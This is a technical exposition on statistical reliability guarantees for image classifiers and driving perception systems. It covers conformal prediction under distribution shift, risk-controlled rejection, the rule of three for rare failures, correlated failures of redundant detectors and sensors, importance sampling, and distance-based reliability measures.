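The guarantee requires only that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives the short proof. The new image's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The set misses the right class only if that score is above the 900th calibration score, and so ranks 901st or higher. The probability of this is at most 10%, however bad the classifier is.

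The 90% is an average over all images. If one in ten calibration images was taken at night, the sets could contain the right class for 94% of day images and only 54% of night images and still reach 90% overall. In a city where half the images are taken at night, they would contain the right class only 74% of the time. The proof doesn't apply in that city because night images are more likely than calibration images to have high scores.

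Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift by giving each calibration image the weight q(x)/p(x). The threshold is the score at or below which 90% of the total weight falls, with the new image's weight placed at the highest possible score. If the weights are right, this restores 90% coverage on average in the new city, but it fails where reweighting fails, such as on snowy images when the calibration set has none.

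Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the shift and adjusts the threshold as results come in. Let α be the permitted share of misses and αₜ the level used for image t. After each image,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the set missed the right class and 0 if it didn't. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next set larger. Adding up these changes over T images gives

(share of misses) − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

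Since the level always stays close to the range 0 to 1, the right-hand side shrinks as T grows. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the share of misses over 10,000 images will be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%, even if an adversary picks the images.

This guarantee requires someone to supply the right answer soon after each prediction, so the method is of little use to a company without labels. It also covers only the long-run average, so it could hold even if the prediction sets were needlessly large by day and missed the right answer far too often every night.

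Argüello Ron and colleagues tried all three versions on their other model, which assigns small patches of an image to one of five classes: four kinds of ground and a background class. They calibrated it on simulated images and tested it on 11,413 patches from 72 photographs. The split and weighted versions returned all five classes for every patch, so the sets always contained the right class but were useless. The adaptive version worked better:

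| Target | Sets that contained the right class | Average number of classes in a set |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.7% | 4.2 of 5 |
| 90% | 90.7% | 3.5 of 5 |
| 80% | 80.6% | 2.5 of 5 |

They attribute the useless sets to the classifier rather than the shift. Their score adds up the predicted probabilities from the most probable class down to the right one. Because this classifier gives almost all the probability to a single class, the sum is nearly 1 whether that class is right or wrong. The threshold therefore became 1, so the sets included every class. The split version also returned all five classes on simulated test images, which supports this explanation.

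The weighted version would probably have failed under this shift anyway. To compute its weights, the researchers trained a model to tell simulated images from photographs by their average colours and contrast. It did so almost perfectly, which left hardly any overlap for the weights to use. The adaptive version needed the right answer for each patch, and even then its sets were not very informative at the 95% target, ruling out fewer than one class in five on average.

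Kalita and Singh use conformal prediction without any labels. They measure how much small changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or blur, affect the classifier's output, and use this to set how far the top class must lead the runner-up. With a target of 10%, at most 10% of images will both pass this threshold and get a different predicted class when altered in one of these ways. Because calibration needs only unlabelled images, a company can repeat it in each new city. However, the method tests only whether a prediction is stable, not whether it is correct.

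### Rejecting uncertain images

A company can also let the detector answer only when it is fairly certain and pass the other images to a person or a slower model. Risk-controlled rejection sets the threshold so that the error rate among the accepted answers stays below a limit. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested one such procedure on a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of 7.1%:

1. Fix a list of possible thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
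2. For each threshold, count the accepted calibration images and the errors among them.
3. Compute a Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the error rate, with a Bonferroni correction that keeps the total chance of a mistake at 5% across the 315 rules tested.
4. Among the rules with an upper limit below the target, choose the one that accepts the most images.

With 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 5%, the best rule for one measure of uncertainty accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong. The observed rate is well below the target because the procedure allows for sampling variability in the calibration images and for the choice among 315 rules. Even a rule with no errors would need to accept at least 171 calibration images to qualify. With 250 calibration images, two of the five uncertainty measures could not meet the 5% target.

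The certificate assumes that calibration images and future images are independent draws from the same population. *ShiftGuard* reports no tests on shifted images, and its results come from a single training run on one dataset. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) tested a related method on shifted images. This method accepts a classifier's own labels for images on which the classifier is confident enough. Changing the brightness of ImageNet photographs left the share of wrong labels fairly stable, but the method accepted fewer correct labels. But brightness is one of the milder corruptions, and the method has no guarantee under shift.

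Suppose the detector from the old city gets 2% of its accepted answers wrong by day and 12% at night. If one accepted image in ten is taken at night, the error rate is 3%, within a 5% limit. If half are, it rises to 7%, although neither the detector nor the threshold has changed. To certify a threshold for the new city, the company would need a random sample of labelled images from there.

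## Claims about rare failures

A thousand images are enough to measure an error rate of 5%. A company that puts its detector into cars also needs to know about failures that happen once in millions of kilometres. A test of ordinary size will probably contain none of these, so the company has to work out how much it can conclude from a test with no failures.

### No failure in N trials

If each of N independent trials fails with probability p, all of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit for p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

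(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

By the rule of three, if N independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. After 2,000 images without a failure, the rate could still be 0.15%, and a claim of less than one failure in a million requires three million trials without a failure. The limit rises to 4.6/N for 99% confidence and 9.2/N for 99.99%. With one failure, the 95% limit is 4.7/N, and with two it is 6.3/N.

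Even a system that meets the claim can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the claimed limit p, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 1/28 of the limit.

### How many labelled frames a car would need

In 2017, a German ethics commission stated that approving automated driving systems is justifiable only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimated how many labelled camera frames it would take to prove directly that such a system causes fewer deaths than human drivers.

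| Factor | Best case | Worst case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | German statistics for 2019, with an assumed factor of 10 in the worst case |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m | Assumption |
| Factor for statistical evidence | 3.0 | 9.2 | Rule of three, at 95% or 99.99% confidence |
| Required improvement on human drivers | 10 times | 100 times | Assumption |
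| Share of the permitted risk left for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 | Assumption |
| Labelled frames | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion | |

The worst case requires about 15,000 times as many frames as the best case. The choice of confidence level accounts for a factor of only three, and the assumptions account for the remaining factor of 5,000. Gottschalk and colleagues call these assumptions ad hoc and ask for research and public debate on them. Even the best case is unaffordable, because labelling at about €0.78 per frame would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

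The most doubtful statistical assumption is that frames ten metres apart are independent, because they still share the weather, the light and the street. This assumption matters less if the requirement is measured in kilometres instead of frames. The best case requires 15 billion km without a fatal perception failure, about as far as everyone in Germany drove in a week in 2019. Labelling more frames per kilometre would not shorten that distance.

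Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that direct proof of safety without assumptions is largely infeasible. This doesn't mean automated cars are less safe than human drivers. They also point out that German law on supervised automated driving at the time specified sensing equipment but set no minimum performance for the AI that interprets its data.

### Two detectors instead of one

A common proposal is to install two detectors and brake if either sees a pedestrian. The system then misses a pedestrian only if both detectors do. Let each fail with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their failures. The covariance of the two failures is P(both fail) − p², and it also equals r times the variance p(1 − p). Therefore

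P(both fail) = p² + r p(1 − p).

For detectors that each fail once in a thousand times, this gives:

| Correlation r | Joint failures per million | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 2 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 101 | 101 times |
| 0.6 | 600 | 600 times |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second detector fails in about 60% of the cases where the first does, so adding it prevents only about 40% of the failures. It also adds its own false alarms.

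If the failures were independent, redundancy would greatly reduce the data needed for testing. Showing that each detector fails less than once in a million times would be enough to show that both fail together less than once in a trillion. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, in the best case, two independent detectors would need 52 million labelled frames instead of 1.5 trillion. With a correlation of just 0.01, the number rises to 37 billion. The 52 million figure treats two failures in the same kilometre as a joint failure, and counting in steps of ten metres would reduce it to about 5 million.

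The company would also have to prove that the correlation is low. For independent failures, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 1/√N. If the permitted rate of joint failures is p_tol, the correlation must be no larger than about √p_tol, so proving this takes about 2.7/p_tol trials. That is nearly as many as the 3/p_tol needed to test the whole system directly. Redundancy therefore reduces the testing needed only if the company has some other reason to believe the failures are nearly independent.

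Experiments suggest that different networks' failures are not independent. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and the objects in CIFAR-10. When both networks learned from the same images, their failures had a correlation of 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on objects. Training them on separate images reduced the correlations to 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the architecture or how the initial weights were set made hardly any difference. The networks failed on about 10% of the letters and a third of the objects, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly failures correlate when they are as rare as one in a thousand.

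Training the networks to make different mistakes helped a little. With a mild penalty for shared mistakes, two networks that voted together gained almost one percentage point in accuracy. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but lowered the networks' average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

Giving each of five networks a view of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle worked better, and the average correlation fell to 0.24. All five were still wrong at the same time on about 3% of digits, compared with about 0.1% if their failures had been independent.

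### Cameras and lasers

Cars can combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Because the two sensors work so differently, one might expect them to fail independently. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same nuScenes road scenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. The last two columns of the table follow from their counts.

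| Distance | Camera missed | LiDAR missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

These correlations are lower than those between networks that see the same image, so a second type of sensor helps. Part of the overall correlation of 0.40 arises because distant objects are hard for both sensors. But if each detector failed once in a thousand times, even the correlation of 0.16 at close range would make joint failures about 160 times as common as they would be if the detectors failed independently.

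The miss rates are high because they cover single frames and every labelled object, however small or hidden, so they aren't the miss rates of a complete driving system. They also depend on the two detectors chosen. Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather or lighting, either of which could raise the correlation by making many objects hard for both sensors to detect.

Some causes of failure inherently affect both sensors. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) cites a hazard analysis that lists reflective and transparent objects among them. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), redundancy can also fail when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines them, or when a calibration error shifts one sensor's view although both sensors appear healthy. A test on well-synchronised recordings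 would miss such faults.

### Hard scenes in simulation

A developer can also simulate dangerous scenes far more often than they occur, then correct for their true frequency. This method, called importance sampling, uses the same kind of weights as the correction for too few night images. *Measuring Reliability of Object Detection Algorithms for Automated Driving Perception Tasks* (Xu, Blanchet and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which researchers fitted a model of human drivers to real traffic data and used it to generate critical manoeuvres, such as another car cutting in.

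Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 is a dangerous cut-in and that the automated car crashes in 1% of these. If crashes happen only in such cut-ins, the overall crash rate is one in ten million encounters. Simulating 10,000 dangerous cut-ins produces about 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. Simulating ordinary traffic would take a billion encounters to reach the same precision. (Multi-level splitting, which finds rare failures in stages, can help when nobody knows in advance which scenes are dangerous.)

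This method avoids the need for a large sample, but only if the developer knows how often the hard scenes occur and the system fails in simulation as often as it would on the road. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as the developer assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, however many scenes the developer simulates. The second condition is especially doubtful for image-based systems, because a detector may react differently to a computer-generated pedestrian than to a real one.

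After a software update, the developer can easily rerun the same scenes. For a new city, the developer has to estimate again how often each scene occurs, and the city may have hazards that the simulator lacks.

### Credit from an earlier version

Few companies test a completely new system. If an earlier version drove M km without a failure, a Bayesian analysis can use this as prior evidence about the new version. Suppose the prior for the failure rate is an exponential distribution with mean 1/M. After the new version has driven N clean kilometres, the mean becomes 1/(M + N), and the 95% upper limit is

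3/(M + N).

The rule of three then applies to the total kilometres of both versions. If the company gives the old kilometres a weight w between 0 and 1, the limit becomes 3/(wM + N).

Suppose the old version drove 300 million km without a death and the new one has driven 1 million. If the old version's distance gets full credit, the upper limit on the new version's death rate is one per 100 million km. With 10% credit, it is one per 10 million km, and with none, one per 333,000 km. The limit depends almost entirely on w, the fraction of credit, which the company has to choose.

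Giving full credit for the old version's kilometres assumes that the new version fails no more often. This may be reasonable if the update changes only the passenger display, but retraining the detector can change how it handles corrupted images even if its ordinary accuracy stays the same, as D'Amour and colleagues found. Entering a new city also reduces the credit, even with unchanged software, because the old kilometres come from different streets.

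A short test after an update can still rule out a serious new flaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the update introduced a flaw that causes one death per million kilometres. This possibility alone adds one expected death per 100 million kilometres. After three million kilometres without a death, the probability of the flaw falls to about 0.05%. Such a test can't show that the new version is as safe as the old one, but it removes much of the risk from the worst mistakes.

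### Counting events on the road

Less serious events than deaths happen more often, so they are easier to count. Gottschalk and colleagues note that using injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed by a factor of roughly a hundred. Near-collisions would reduce it further. Suppose there is one death for every 10,000 near-collisions. To show that there is less than one death per 100 million km, a company would then need to show that there is less than one near-collision per 10,000 km. That takes 30,000 km without a near-collision, instead of 300 million km without a death.

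Estimating deaths from near-collisions requires the ratio between the two to be known and stable. An update that makes a car brake more gently could reduce recorded emergency stops without preventing any deaths. In a new city with faster roads, a larger share of collisions would be fatal.

Evaluators also have to find the events in the recordings. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, does this. Software marks possible events, and several levels of human reviewers check random samples. If reviewers check half of the marked events and confirm three, the estimated total is six. The number of events in m miles follows a Poisson distribution with mean θm, where θ is the rate per mile. The method assumes the software misses no events and the final reviewers make no mistakes.

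In Waymo's simulations of rare events, the coverage of standard 90% Wald and bootstrap intervals could fall to about 60% when there were 11 real events on average and only a small share of the candidates was checked. An interval based on the gamma distribution had about 97% coverage but was up to three times as wide as the bootstrap interval. The wider interval is the better choice for deciding whether to release new software.

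Waymo evaluates each new version of its driving software on roads and in simulation before releasing it. A company that relied only on data from customers' cars would learn a version's failure rate after exposing the public to that version.

### Reliability up to a stated distance

A company can also limit its claim to conditions it has tested, such as pedestrians within 30 metres in daylight. Distance matters because the car needs room to stop. For a car at speed v that reacts after t seconds and brakes with deceleration a, Xu and colleagues use the stopping distance

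v²/(2a) + tv.

One study combined a car's stopping distance with the errors in the distances that three detectors reported on KITTI images, to estimate the probability of a collision at each speed and reported distance. The stopping distance at 64 km/h is about 25 metres, assuming a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and hard braking of 6.86 m/s². The estimates became very unstable beyond 50 metres, because almost 90% of the objects in the data were closer than that. To get more data, the study treated objects in the same image as independent, an assumption that fails when glare or a badly aligned camera affects several of them.

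Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose to report the greatest distance at which a detector is still reliable. Their score for each image is the detector's confidence multiplied by the overlap between its box and the correct one. They fit a smooth curve μ(x) to the average score at distance x, and estimate the standard deviation σ(x) separately for each stretch over which it stays roughly constant. If the scores are normally distributed, the probability that a score exceeds a quality threshold q is greater than t when

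μ(x) − q > σ(x) Φ⁻¹(t).

The Perception Characteristics Distance is the largest distance x that meets this condition. If the average score at a given distance is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the probability of a score above 0.5 is 69%, so the detector is reliable at that distance for t = 0.5 but not for t = 0.9. Jiang and colleagues use t = 0.5 in their main illustration. At that value, Φ⁻¹(t) is zero, so the variation between images has no effect on the result.

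They tested the measure on a closed track in Virginia with artificial rain, using a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances of 4 to 250 metres. The main text gives the rainfall as 64 mm per hour, but the supplement gives 20 and 40. The table shows the distance in metres, averaged over many combinations of q and t, first for the car and then for the pedestrian.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
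|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 / 25 | 57 / 19 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 4 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 / 22 | 87 / 13 | 30 / 14 | 34 / 10 |
| DyHead | 71 / 22 | 66 / 21 | 22 / 10 | 37 / 6 |
| YOLOX | 73 / 14 | 52 / 8 | 24 / 6 | 32 / 3 |
| GLIP | 60 / 27 | 43 / 35 | 37 / 24 | 34 / 14 |

Deformable DETR has the longest detection range for the car on a clear day but the shortest on a rainy night, so a single daytime figure would be a poor basis for choosing a detector. On rainy nights, even the best average detection distance for the pedestrian is slightly less than the 25 metres needed to stop from 64 km/h, and a wet road would make the stopping distance longer. The study had no clear nights, so it can't separate the effects of darkness and rain.

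The measure can also disagree with average precision. On rainy nights, DyHead had the higher average precision for the car, but GLIP had the longer range because its scores were higher and steadier. The two kinds of measure broadly agreed in 11 of the 16 experiments.

Jiang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these distances. Each condition has a few hundred images of one car and one dummy on one track, and neighbouring frames are correlated, so small differences mean little. For example, GLIP's range for the pedestrian was longer in daytime rain (35 metres) than in clear weather (27 metres), but this difference may not be meaningful.

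The measure is also not suited to very rare failures, because the normal distribution describes such extreme cases poorly. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a quality threshold of 0.5, a reliability of 99.9% would require an average score of 1.12, but no score can exceed 1.

### A safety assurance for whole rooms

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, give a guarantee for a complete task, in which a four-legged robot crosses a room without hitting a chair. They use conformal prediction but treat the room, not the image, as the unit:

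1. Collect about 400 rooms in which the positions of all the chairs are known.
2. In each room, find how much the detector's boxes must grow to cover every chair in view from every sampled viewpoint.
3. Choose an enlargement that is sufficient in most of the rooms.
4. Enlarge every box by this amount in new rooms, and let the robot move only through space that it has found to be free.

Each room contributes only one number, so correlation between images from the same room doesn't matter. The robot's path depends on its detector's output, so changing the detector changes the images it will receive. Ordinary test sets don't account for this. Using the worst viewpoint solves the problem, whereas a guarantee for the average viewpoint could fail as soon as the robot took another path.

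The goal was for the robot to be safe in at least 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence that the sample of rooms was not misleading. This required enlarging the boxes by 0.73 metres, while a version calibrated on the average viewpoint enlarged them by only 0.02 metres. In 30 arrangements of real chairs, the robot was safe in 27 (90%) with the larger boxes but hit a chair in half with the smaller ones. The exact 95% interval for the 90% safety rate runs from 73% to 98%, so the trials are compatible with the 85% guarantee but do not prove it on their own.

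The guarantee assumes that new rooms are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration rooms and that the obstacles don't move. Because pedestrians move, the guarantee can't simply be transferred to cars. If the detector changes, the developer has to recalculate the enlargement but can reuse the recorded rooms. For a different kind of building, the developer would have to record new rooms.

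An 85% guarantee also does not show that failures are rare. The strictest option in step 3 uses the largest enlargement that any calibration room required. With N rooms, the probability that this enlargement is too small in more than a share p of new rooms is at most (1 − p)^N, the same expression that leads to the rule of three. To show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, the developer would need about 4,600 rooms, and for one in a million, about 4.6 million.
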